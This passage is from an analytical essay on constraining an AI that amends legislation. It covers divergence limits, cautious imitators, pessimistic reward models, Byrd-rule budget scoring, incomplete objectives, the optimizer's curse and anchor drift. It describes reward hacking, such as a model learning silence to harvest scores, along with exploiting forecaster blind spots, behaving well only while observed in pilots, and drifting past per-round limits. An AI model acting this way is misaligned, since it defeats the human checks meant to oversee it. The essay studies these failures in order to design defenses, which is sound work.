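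With a limit of 20 nats, the AI learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. A silent exchange uses few tokens, so the AI could collect this score many times. It also switched from double to single spacing between lines to fit in more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it couldn't reach complete silence, but it used most of the permitted divergence to move towards it.

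GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It judged the original Mixtral's teacher better than the 10-nat AI's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat AI's in 88.7%. It also judged the original more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat AI in 96% of comparisons.

Under a limit of 10 nats, an AI can do with certainty only what the base model does at least once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the AI's behavior differs from people's by more than the measured divergence.

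Cohen and colleagues showed that an AI can turn a good imitator towards simple behavior that people would hardly ever choose, but their experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The behavior in this case was silence, and they did not show that high-scoring behavior is simple in general. The sample was also small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the AI had learned too little.

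### Total divergence and divergence per word

Developers often add a KL penalty for each token, which makes it natural to report an average per token. That average is misleading in the teacher experiment, where the 20-nat limit comes to only 0.08 nats per token, because most of the AI's divergence came at the start. After the first few silences, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total limit, the divergence per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a 10-nat limit and rose with a 20-nat limit.

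A limit of 0.04 nats per word, about the same rate as the teacher's 10-nat limit, would allow an AI 200 nats for a 5,000-word statute. The AI could then make 14 separate one-in-a-million changes with certainty.

The same problem arises across policies. Suppose a government allows a total of 20 nats a year and the AI amends 1,000 policies. An even split gives each policy 0.02 nats, which would let the AI raise the probability of a popular amendment from 50% to only 60%. But it could also raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 0.3% per policy, which would mean about three disasters a year. The AI could also use the whole 20 nats on one policy.

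A limit on total variation distance, the measure Anthis and colleagues applied to budgets, is even weaker. Under a 5% limit, the AI can take 5 percentage points of probability from ordinary amendments and give them to the highest-scoring text, even if no human would ever write it. With 1,000 policies a year, the AI would choose such a text about 50 times. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this kind of limit only the highest-scoring actions gain probability, even if the base distribution describes people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out texts that have no probability under the base distribution.

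### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose three plausible hypotheses about the drafters put the probability that they would write a clause at 2%, 1% and 0.01%. The cautious imitator uses 0.01%, whereas an ordinary one would use a weighted average of the three.

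If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so an AI within 5 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 5 nats of people. The cautious imitator fixes the flaw in ordinary imitation because a single plausible hypothesis under which people never write the clause is enough to rule it out.

The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%. If they add up to 70%, the imitator asks a person what to do the other 30% of the time. It asks less often as it learns, and the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. That sum could be finite even with many requests. If the probability of asking at decision number *t* were 1/√*t*, for example, the imitator would ask about 200 times in its first 10,000 decisions. A legislature could probably handle that many requests, but they would tend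 to come in unfamiliar situations, when drafters are busiest.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at a practical scale. An approximation could use several language models and take the lowest probability any of them assigns, but the models might all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. They also accept that any limit that keeps an AI from acting in radically inhuman ways may prevent some of the benefits of superhuman intelligence.

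### Penalizing unlikely states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the idea of staying close to a base distribution but change what the limit measures. They replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

*χ*²(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P(x)*²/*Q(x)* − 1

Squaring *P(x)* makes large ratios count for much more. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls from 1.7 to 0.003 nats down the table, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10 million to 10 billion. A limit of 4 on the chi-squared divergence lets an AI raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to only about 0.2%. The same limit guarantees a KL divergence of at most 1.6 nats, but a KL limit of 1.6 nats alone would let the AI raise that probability to about 15%.

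Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the true objective. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy score and the true value under the base distribution. If *G* is the AI's gain in proxy score and *T* its gain in true value, both measured in standard deviations under the base distribution, then

*T* ≥ (1/*r*) × [*G* − √((1 − *r*²) *χ*²)]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, the last term is 1.2. If the proxy gain is 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is 1, the formula does not rule out a loss. A government could estimate the correlation by having people rate a random sample of ordinary human amendments.

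The other change is to compare the states an AI brings about instead of its actions. Small differences in each action can add up to a very different state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an AI gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose level moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee a minimum gain in true value.

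One of their tests concerns public policy. An AI sets restrictions during a simulated pandemic, and its proxy score leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The following table gives the median true score, where higher is better:

| How the AI chose restrictions | True score |
|---|---|
| Pursuing the proxy without a limit | −29.57 |
| Base policy | −12.26 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 |
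| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −12.29 |
| KL penalty on states | −10.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −10.68 |
| Pursuing the true objective | −2.65 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, but only the penalties on states clearly improved on the base policy. The best of them achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. Chi-squared did slightly worse than KL here, although across all the tests it usually did as well or better. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a government would have to choose the strength without knowing that score.

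*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy. Neither the definition nor the penalty removes the problem that Cohen and colleagues raise, because both still need a base distribution. If an imitator gives a probability of one in 1,000 to a clause that people never write, an AI can use that clause 5% of the time with a chi-squared divergence of only 2.4. A limit on states also requires someone to predict which states a law will lead to.

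### Making the score pessimistic

Another approach is to repair the score. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first train a standard reward model on human comparisons. They then repeatedly draw several answers from a language model, pick the one with the highest score, and adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while requiring the reward model to keep predicting the human comparisons well. The reward model can therefore lower the score of an answer it overrated, but it cannot easily lower the score of one that the data show people prefer.

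On a standard test of summarizing online posts, best-of-*n* beat human summaries 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues then trained a language model on the pessimistic score with no KL penalty, and it performed well despite a high divergence from the original data. They conclude that the pessimistic score makes the penalty unnecessary and that the penalty can exclude good answers. This fits the objection that human drafters rarely write the best policies.

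A pessimistic score for the housing Act would presumably give little credit for payments until 2930, since no comparison would show that people want them. But Xu and colleagues guarantee good performance only relative to policies that the comparison data cover. Their training corrects the errors that its own search finds, but a capable optimizer that searches better than best-of-*n* could find others. A system whose summaries still lose to human ones about 60% of the time is far from being such an optimizer.

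### Situations without a precedent

A governing AI would often have to act in situations that nobody has legislated for. If an epidemic closed every hotel, for example, the levy in the housing Act would raise nothing. Drafters have amended many housing laws, but never one that suddenly lost its funding, so a model of their behavior can't predict with confidence what they would write. It may give some probability to a simple clause such as "The housing office may take any measures it considers necessary."

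If the model of human drafters assigns the clause a probability of one in 1,000, the AI can add it every time with a divergence of only 6.9 nats. If only one drafter in a million would actually have written it, the divergence from real drafters is 13.8 nats, but nobody can measure that until drafters have faced the same situation many times. Emergencies are rare, so the base distribution is least reliable in the situations where the case for letting the AI act is strongest.

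The AI may also help to create such situations. Once it has set up a new kind of office, every later amendment to that office's powers falls outside the human record. Adding the AI's own amendments to the record would make the situation look familiar but also shift the anchor towards the AI.

A government could forbid the AI to amend proposals in unprecedented situations and let it only choose among those humans have written. But every situation is new in some respect, so somebody has to decide which differences matter. Disagreement between several models of human drafters could serve as a warning, as in the cautious imitator. If one model predicts that drafters would raise a new tax when the hotels close and another predicts that they would suspend the payments, the AI should send the housing Act back to people. If the models agree, their predictions may be well supported, or they may all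 contain the same error because the models learned from the same laws.

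## Can predicted consequences be trusted when the policy is written to meet them?

A limit on predicted consequences requires a forecast rather than a record of what drafters wrote in the past, so it could still apply on the day every hotel closes. But the AI would write each amendment knowing which forecast it has to satisfy. Members of the US Congress have written bills under similar conditions for about 40 years.

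### A limit on later deficits

Opponents of a bill can usually delay it in the US Senate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. A budget procedure called reconciliation caps the time for debate, so a simple majority can pass the bill. In exchange, the bill has to obey the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025), one part of the rule concerns the years after the budget window, the period that the budget plan covers. If *D_t(x)* is the predicted change in the deficit in year *t* under the bill *x*, each committee's part of the bill has to satisfy

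*D_t(x)* ≤ 0 for every year *t* after the window

This sets a hard limit of zero on a predicted effect. If a bill is predicted to raise the deficit in even one year after the budget window, a senator can object to the provisions responsible, and they are removed unless 60 senators vote to keep them. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency of Congress, normally makes the forecast. CBO seldom gives figures for those later years, but it may state whether the deficit would rise.

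The rule does stop some proposals. In 2003, Senator Sessions proposed an amendment to end certain tax increases in 2015. Those increases helped pay for temporary tax cuts. The amendment failed because the deficit would have risen after the window closed in 2013.

### Tax cuts with an end date

In 2001, Congress passed tax cuts estimated to cost $1.35 trillion through 2011. All of them were due to expire by the end of 2010. Esenwein and Shvedov (2007), in *Expiration of the 2001 Through 2006 Tax Cuts*, explain that Congress chose this date to avoid breaking the Byrd rule. Expired tax cuts add nothing to later deficits, so the bill complied.

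Few people expected these tax cuts to expire on schedule. By 2007, CBO was estimating that extending them and some later cuts would cost $1.9 trillion over ten years, before interest. A law signed in January 2013 made 82% of the cuts permanent, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Budget Deal Makes Permanent 82 Percent of President Bush's Tax Cuts*.

The 2001 forecast may have been correct, since it gave the cost of the tax cuts if they ended on schedule, and the later costs came from new laws. A longer forecast would have missed those costs too, because it would have shown zero for every year after 2010. To include them, the forecaster would have had to predict what later legislators would do. A longer forecast would show the effect of Edit A, but an AI could get a result similar to that of the tax cuts without changing the end date. It could make the housing payments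 so generous until 2030 that no government would dare let them expire.

### One law, two baselines

For the same reason, Congress set the individual income tax cuts of 2017 to expire after 2025. Republican senators later wanted to make them permanent. CBO's usual "current law" baseline assumes that expiring tax cuts expire, so measured against that baseline, a permanent extension would have raised the deficit after the window. As Brookings' *What are budget baselines* points out, the senators would have had to find offsetting savings or set another end date.

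Senate Republicans changed the baseline used to estimate the bill's cost. The Hill's *Senate budget blueprint empowers GOP chair* describes how Lindsey Graham, chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, claimed the authority to set it himself. His "current policy" baseline assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 tax law would continue whether or not the bill passed, so extending them added nothing to the bill's estimated cost.

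The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the bill both ways. The first two rows below come from its letter to Senator Jeff Merkley, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025). The last row combines CBO's final estimate (2025) with the CBO current-policy figure reported in the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

| | Current law baseline | Current policy baseline |
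|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part of the Senate bill, 2025–2034 | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits | Cuts deficits by $0.3 trillion |
| Does that part raise deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |
| Whole law as enacted, 2025–2034 | Adds $3.4 trillion | Cuts $366 billion |

The two figures for the enacted law are almost $3.8 trillion apart, although both describe the same text and come from the same forecaster.

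Supporters had a serious argument for the new baseline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked why anyone spoke of extending the cuts when they were already "the current tax policy", according to Thomson Reuters' *Tax reform scoring tactic risky, say experts*. A family whose tax rate stays the same from 2025 to 2026 will hardly notice a change. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both parties had used such baselines before. But Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, warned that the Senate's plan "sets a dangerous precedent", according to Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025).

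Either baseline is defensible if Congress always uses the same one, but switching between them can leave costs out of the score. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. Congress passes it for five years under the current-law baseline, and it scores as $500 billion. Congress then extends it for five more years under the current-policy baseline, and the extension scores as zero. The tax cut costs $1 trillion over the ten years, but the two scores total only $500 billion. House Budget Committee Democrats complain in *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* (2025) that the current-policy estimate itself contained "internally inconsistent assumptions about expiring policies".

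The length of the forecast period also matters, because a bill can break a five-year limit on deficits and still meet a ten-year one. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the Senate's June version of the bill, measured against the current policy baseline, would raise deficits by $492 billion over the first five years but cut them by $508 billion over all ten.

Congress can also erase a running total. A separate budget law requires scorecards of what new laws add to the deficit, and automatic spending cuts when the scorecards show a debit. The White House (2026) reported that no cuts followed in January 2026 because a funding law had set the scorecards to zero for all years. Unlike Congress, an AI under a limit shouldn't be entitled to change its own rules, so somebody else has to set the baseline, the horizon and the running total before the AI starts to write.

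### Costs that fall outside the score

The Byrd rule's score covers only the federal budget, and leaves out Social Security's trust funds and the Postal Service. A bill can therefore improve its score by moving costs to somebody else. The 2025 law requires states to pay part of the cost of food benefits and a larger share of the administrative costs. The part of the law with these provisions lowers federal deficits by $121 billion over ten years, but the states' extra costs don't count against it. CBO also predicts that the law will leave 10 million more people without health insurance in 2034, but that figure appears in a note and doesn't affect the total.

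The standard estimate also leaves out interest on the additional debt. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* puts that interest at nearly $700 billion for the Senate's version. According to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*, CBO later put the figure for the enacted law at $4.1 trillion, about $700 billion more than its July estimate.

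Many legislators wanted states to pay more for its own sake, so these omissions don't prove that anyone moved costs to improve the score. But a capable optimizer under a limit on federal spending would find such transfers even if no one wanted them.

The Senate recognizes that a budget score misses most of what a policy does, so another part of the Byrd rule removes provisions whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to their other effects. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, has to judge which provisions those are. A minimum wage increase failed this test in 2021, although CBO had estimated that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits.

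Drafters have found ways around this test too. In 2015, House Republicans passed a bill to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that repeal would break the rule, because the policy change was far larger than the budget savings. Senators then kept the requirement but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. The parliamentarian accepted this as a budgetary adjustment, though some people argued that it amounted to the same policy.

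### Objectives that leave something out

A budget score is one example of an objective that covers only part of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a machine pursues such an objective as far as it can. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that people value, and the proxy objective counts only some of them. Resources are scarce, so the machine can reach a state *s* only if

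*C(s)* ≤ 0

where *C* rises with every attribute. Giving up a little of one attribute therefore always makes room for a little more of another. If the first is missing from the objective and the second is in it, the machine makes the trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

Their example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely difficult. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy objective. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero, the result looks like this:

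| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement were too low, and then does harm. A limit that stopped the machine partway would give the best result, but the proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide where to stop.

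The loss is small here because nothing can fall below zero. The main theorem covers losses of any size. For any level *u*, however terrible, the machine will eventually push the true value down to *u* or lower if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if the possible states worth at least *u* form a bounded set. The second condition means that no attribute can become extreme while people remain that well off. It would fail if, for example, enormous gains in revenue could make up for any loss of well-being, and an incomplete objective might then do no harm. The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the machine pushes it as far as possible.

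The housing Act only partly fits the model. An AI that maximizes support for households and ignores hotels would raise the levy for as long as this brought in more money. It would stop well before 90%, because a levy that high would close most hotels and might raise less than a levy of 10%. Hotels would keep only as much protection as the payments require. A group that contributes nothing to the objective, such as hotel guests on low incomes, would have no protection.

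A longer list of measures helps, but it usually can't be complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to contracts, which leave things out because foreseeing every case is impossible or too expensive and because courts can't enforce every term. Marklund and colleagues point out that an objective can contain no more bits of information about its designers' preferences than the designers have supplied, whether they write rules or rate examples.

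### The best-looking of a thousand

Even a complete list has to rely on forecasts that contain errors. Choosing the option with the best forecast tends to pick one whose error is favorable, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, show can cause substantial disappointment. Suppose several amendments have the same true value and each forecast has an independent error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Every forecast is right on average, but the highest one is too high by

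E[max(*e*_1, …, *e_n*)]

where *e_i* is the error in forecast *i*. With three options, this is 0.85 standard deviations. The same formula gives the figures for larger searches:

| Amendments compared | How much too good the best one looks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because a better option can win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler first reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, but they corrected it to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The effect is also weaker when the options have similar errors. If 1,000 versions of one amendment have errors with a correlation of 0.9, the predicted advantage of the best-looking version over the average one is too high by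 only about 1.0 standard deviation.

The same thing happens under a hard limit. Suppose an amendment to the housing Act may raise annual spending by at most $1.2 million, or 5%. The AI considers 1,000 amendments that would each actually raise spending by $3 million, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of $1 million. About 36 of the amendments will appear to meet the limit. On average, the one with the lowest forecast will appear to save about $240,000.

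Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each forecast towards what is normal for such options. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after them, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, the adjusted forecast is

*m* + [*τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)] × (*f* − *m*)

where *f* is the original forecast, *m* the average true effect of such amendments, *τ* the standard deviation of their true effects and *σ* that of the forecast errors. If *m* is $3 million, *τ* is $0.5 million and *σ* is $1 million, a forecast saving of $240,000 becomes a cost of about $2.35 million, and the amendment fails.

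The adjustment works however many options the AI has compared, provided that *m*, *τ* and *σ* are right for those options. Officials would probably estimate them from human amendments. An AI's amendments could be very different, and the AI might be searching for forecast errors rather than finding them by chance.

### When the AI predicts better than its reviewers

Suppose 60% of eligible households would apply for the housing payments, and the finance ministry's model treats that share as fixed. The AI knows the share can change, and it amends section 4 so that the office sends every eligible household a completed form to sign. As a result, 95% apply. The ministry forecasts 6,000 payments a year under both versions, but the amended Act results in 9,500, which raises spending by 58%.

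The limit was supposed to prevent a large rise in spending without human approval. It failed, even though many people would welcome this amendment, because the AI understood the policy better than the forecaster did. The optimizer's curse requires only chance errors in the forecasts and many options to choose from, whereas an AI that knows where the official model is wrong can exploit the same error every time.

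Letting the AI make the official forecast would remove the gap in knowledge, but the AI would then have a reason to report whatever figure meets the limit. The government could instead reward the AI for accuracy, but it couldn't check a forecast for 2036 until that year, and by then the AI might have influenced the result. It would be safer to use a separate AI that forecasts effects without knowing how the amending AI scores them, and that gains nothing from the adoption of any amendment.

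Before relying on such a forecaster, a government should have it predict the results of real laws that have not yet taken effect and compare its record with CBO's. Old laws make a poor test because the forecaster's training data may include their results. A good record on ordinary laws would show only that the forecaster is accurate on average. It could still fail on the few amendments that another AI had selected because the forecaster misjudged them. The test should therefore include amendments that a strong AI system wrote specifically to produce wrong forecasts.

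### Independent forecasters

An independent forecaster can make a policy's predicted effects public, but it can't make lawmakers act on them. CBO published its current-law estimate alongside the one the Senate preferred, so anyone could see the predicted $3.4 trillion increase in deficits, but the law still passed. Newsday (2025) reported that many Republicans disputed the reliability of CBO's work. The White House Council of Economic Advisers predicted that the Senate's version would instead cut deficits by $2.1 to $2.3 trillion through economic growth. That differs from CBO's figure for the final law by more than $5 trillion, so choosing the forecaster can matter as much as choosing the baseline.

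Independence is more useful against random errors. In the example with 1,000 amendments, officials could send the AI's choice to a new team whose forecasts the AI has never seen. The AI can't have picked the amendment to exploit that team's errors, so the team would wrongly approve it only 3.6% of the time. As with human reviewers, this works only if the AI can't keep submitting amendments. If it could submit all 36 that passed the first forecast, there would be a 73% chance that at least one passed the second.

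Averaging several forecasts works even better if their errors are independent. With five forecasters, the expected number of wrongly approved amendments among the 1,000 falls from 36 to about 0.03. None of this helps if all five models treat the share of households that apply as fixed.

### Worst-case limits

An average can also hide the one correct forecast. If four forecasters predict no change in spending and the fifth correctly predicts a rise of $4 million, the average is $0.8 million and the amendment passes. A worst-case limit, which requires every forecast to stay below $1.2 million, would block it.

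Requiring an amendment to pass every forecast also blocks many harmless ones. An amendment that has no effect on spending passes a single forecast with the same random errors 88% of the time, but it passes all of five independent forecasts only 54% of the time. A worst-case limit could also test a range of assumptions within one model. Letting the share of households that apply vary between 60% and 100% would expose the completed forms, but it would also block most other changes to how people apply, and somebody would first have to think of varying that share.

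### End dates with a later review

An end date lets people judge a policy by its results rather than by a forecast. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work supports this in theory, because a machine can keep producing value if people regularly update its objective as conditions change. The tax cuts of 2001 are a discouraging precedent, because people had built their budgets around them by the time they were about to end. If those and other temporary cuts had all lapsed, taxes would have risen by more than $500 billion in 2013, an average of almost $3,500 per household, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What did the American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 do*. Congress did let some of the cuts end for the highest-income taxpayers, so the end date had some effect.

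Those dates existed to satisfy a scoring rule, and a date meant for review could work better. When an AI's amendment ends, the original proposal could take effect. If the AI had raised the housing payments from $200 to $300, a household would then go back to $200 instead of losing the whole payment, which would make it easier to let the amendment lapse. Any renewal should count at its full cost, because a current policy baseline would make renewal look free and the review would start with the AI's amendment as the default.

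### Pilot schemes

A pilot scheme tests an amendment before it applies to everyone. The government could choose ten of 100 districts at random, apply the amended Act there and the original proposal elsewhere, and compare the results. It would learn within months that completed forms bring in many more households, even if no forecaster had expected it. A pilot can also reveal effects that nobody thought to measure, for example if hotel owners in the ten districts complain about a higher levy.

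A pilot would reveal Edit B immediately, because homeowners would receive payments. Edit A would look harmless in any pilot that ended before 2031. Edit C would also look harmless unless the housing office used its new power during the pilot, and the office has a reason not to use it while being observed. Some effects appear only at full scale. For example, landlords may raise rents if every eligible tenant in the country receives $200 a month, but not if only a few do.

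## Which text is the distance measured from?

A pilot scheme compares an amended policy with the original proposal. If the pilot goes well, the amended version may become law, and a year later the AI may propose further changes. Officials must decide whether to measure those changes from the law in force or from the original human proposal, and this choice can matter more than the maximum distance allowed.

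### An anchor that moves

Suppose the AI may change up to ten words per round, measured against the previous version. After 50 rounds it could have changed 500 words, a tenth of a 5,000-word statute, while complying with the limit in every round. In the 48-word housing Act, it could replace every word in five rounds.

A limit of one word per round would not prevent this, as three rounds of changes to section 4 show:

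| | Section 4 | Words changed since the last version |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The housing office may set the form of application. | |
| Round 1 | The housing office may set the terms of application. | 1 |
| Round 2 | The housing office may set the terms of payment. | 1 |
| Round 3 | The housing office may set the amount of payment. | 1 |

The last version arguably lets the office ignore the $200 in section 1. It differs from the proposal by two words, so a one-word limit measured from the proposal would have blocked it.

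A limit on predicted effects drifts in the same way. The budgets that each exceeded their proposals by 5% are an example, since fifty such rounds would multiply spending by about 11.5.

KL divergence, the average log ratio between the AI's probabilities and those of human drafters, drifts even faster. Suppose the limit is 0.1 nats, and people would make some disastrous amendment once in a million times. With a fixed anchor, the AI can raise that probability to 1.2% and no further. But suppose the government retrains its model of drafting on the newest laws after each round, so that the AI's latest habits become the base distribution:

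| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the disaster | 1.2% | 8.7% | 24% | 44% | 66% | 86% | 98% | 100% |

The eight rounds add up to at most 0.8 nats, yet the AI ends up 13.8 nats from human drafters. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Edit distance does obey it, and a maximum-ratio limit is also safer in this respect, since at 0.1 nats per round the AI would need 139 rounds to make the disaster certain.

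### Trust regions

Engineers have good reasons to move the anchor in other settings. Many numerical methods improve a solution step by step, using a simple model of a complicated function. The model is accurate only near the current solution, so the method searches only a trust region around that solution. After each step, it calculates

*ρ* = actual improvement / predicted improvement

In one common version, the radius doubles if *ρ* is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, and it shrinks if *ρ* is below 1/4. The region therefore widens only when the model's predictions are accurate. The new solution becomes the center of the next region.

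A government could adjust a word limit in this way. If the AI predicts that an amendment will bring in 500 more eligible households and 480 apply, *ρ* is 0.96 and the limit might rise from ten words to twenty. If only 100 apply, *ρ* is 0.2 and the limit would fall. This would usefully reward accurate forecasts, but *ρ* measures only whether the AI achieved what it predicted. Suppose the AI makes edit A and its objective counts the years of support written into the law. If it predicts 900 extra years and gets 900, *ρ* is 1 and the limit rises.

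Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. There, a "policy" is the strategy by which an agent chooses actions, and has nothing to do with public policy. Let *η* be a strategy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Calculating *η* for a new strategy is hard, because different actions lead to different situations. Schulman and colleagues use an estimate, *L*, which assumes that the new strategy encounters each situation as often as the old one does. They prove that

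*η*(new) ≥ *L*(new) − *C* × *D*_max(old‖new)

Here *D*_max is the largest KL divergence between the two strategies across all situations. The constant *C* is 4*εγ*/(1 − *γ*)², where *γ* is the discount factor and *ε* is the largest gain or loss from any single action compared with the old strategy's average.

If the agent keeps its old strategy, the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals the old reward. The strategy that maximizes the right-hand side must therefore earn at least as much as the old one. Repeating this gives a series of strategies whose reward never falls, if the agent can calculate the terms exactly.

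The guarantee requires a large estimated gain even for a small step. If *γ* is 0.99 and *ε* is 1, *C* is 39,600, so a step with a divergence of only 0.001 nats needs an estimated gain of almost 40 points. Schulman and colleagues found that such a penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical version instead puts a hard limit on the average divergence across situations, which it estimates from samples. The reward then tends to rise, but this is no longer guaranteed. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a limit on how much reward one such step could lose, but losses can still accumulate over many steps.

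Each step is measured from the current strategy, so none of these results limits the total distance from the first one. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which restates the bound for training language models, also measures from the current strategy. The researchers want drift here, since a simulated robot that starts by flailing has to change completely before it can walk. The bound also protects only the stated objective. If an AI extended the housing payments by one year in every round and its score improved each time, this would count as success under the bound.

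### Resetting the anchor to the best model

Recent experiments with language models show that a fixed anchor can have drawbacks. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems whose answers a program could check. Its accuracy on a separate competition test peaked after about 140 training steps and then fell, while its training reward kept rising. The researchers went back to the best version and continued training from there, using that version as the anchor for a KL penalty.

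The penalty only delayed the fall at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At a strength of 1, it prevented the fall, but the model stopped improving. Anchoring to the original model instead "led to rapid performance deterioration", according to a footnote that gives no figures.

Huang and colleagues suspect the KL penalty failed because it lets a model drop most of what the anchor does. If the anchor uses four methods of solving a problem equally often, a model that always uses one of them diverges from the anchor by only 1.4 nats. An AI drafting legislation could therefore stay fairly close to human drafters and still take the same side in every dispute among them.

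The paper's method, ARMOR, drops the penalty and mixes correct answers from the anchor into the training data. It also calculates each update as if the new model and the anchor were answering together. Average accuracy on three math tests rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for the first model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for another with 8 billion parameters.

With the first model, resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak than never resetting it. With the larger model, accuracy rose quickly when the anchor was reset after every step, but later became unstable. Freezing the anchor after 110 or 180 steps kept the early gains and avoided the instability. When ARMOR was combined with a different training algorithm, fixed and periodically reset anchors both worked well, so the best schedule seems to depend on the setting.

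These results suggest that a permanently fixed anchor will block some improvements, but they are weaker evidence that a government should reset its anchor to the best policy so far. Huang and colleagues could identify their best model using test questions with known answers, but no such test exists for statutes. If the AI's proxy objective decided which version was best, each reset would move the anchor to the text that benefited most from the objective's errors. Also, the original model was only worse at mathematics, whereas the original proposal matters because people chose it.

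### An anchor that the AI picks

Even an anchor that never moves restrains the AI only a little if the AI can choose it from a large file of proposals. Suppose a policy consists of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether homeowners qualify, and the AI may change three answers. There are about a million possible policies, and 1,351 of them lie within the limit around any one proposal. If the proposals are scattered at random, the share of all policies that the AI can reach grows quickly:

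| Proposals on file | Policies within three changes of some proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 99.9997% |

Real proposals cluster around popular ideas, so more of them would be needed to bring the strangest policies within reach. But anyone who wants a strange policy can file a proposal near it.

An unusual proposal may be safe only because of a detail that the AI can change. For example, a Water Rebate Act might give every household $2 a month, with no end date, income limit or exclusion for homeowners, because its drafters thought $2 was too little to justify the paperwork. If the AI's objective is the total money that households receive, it can pick this Act and change "$2" to "$200". That one-word edit would give every household a permanent version of the housing payments, without any of the restrictions that the housing Act's drafters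 wrote.

Quantilizers have the same weakness. If one picks from the top 1% of human amendments to a given proposal, the expected hidden harm is at most 100 times the average for human amendments to that proposal. But this bound doesn't cover the choice of proposal. If all the hidden harm comes from amendments to one proposal out of 100, and the AI can always choose that proposal, the expected harm can be 10,000 times the average across all 100 proposals.

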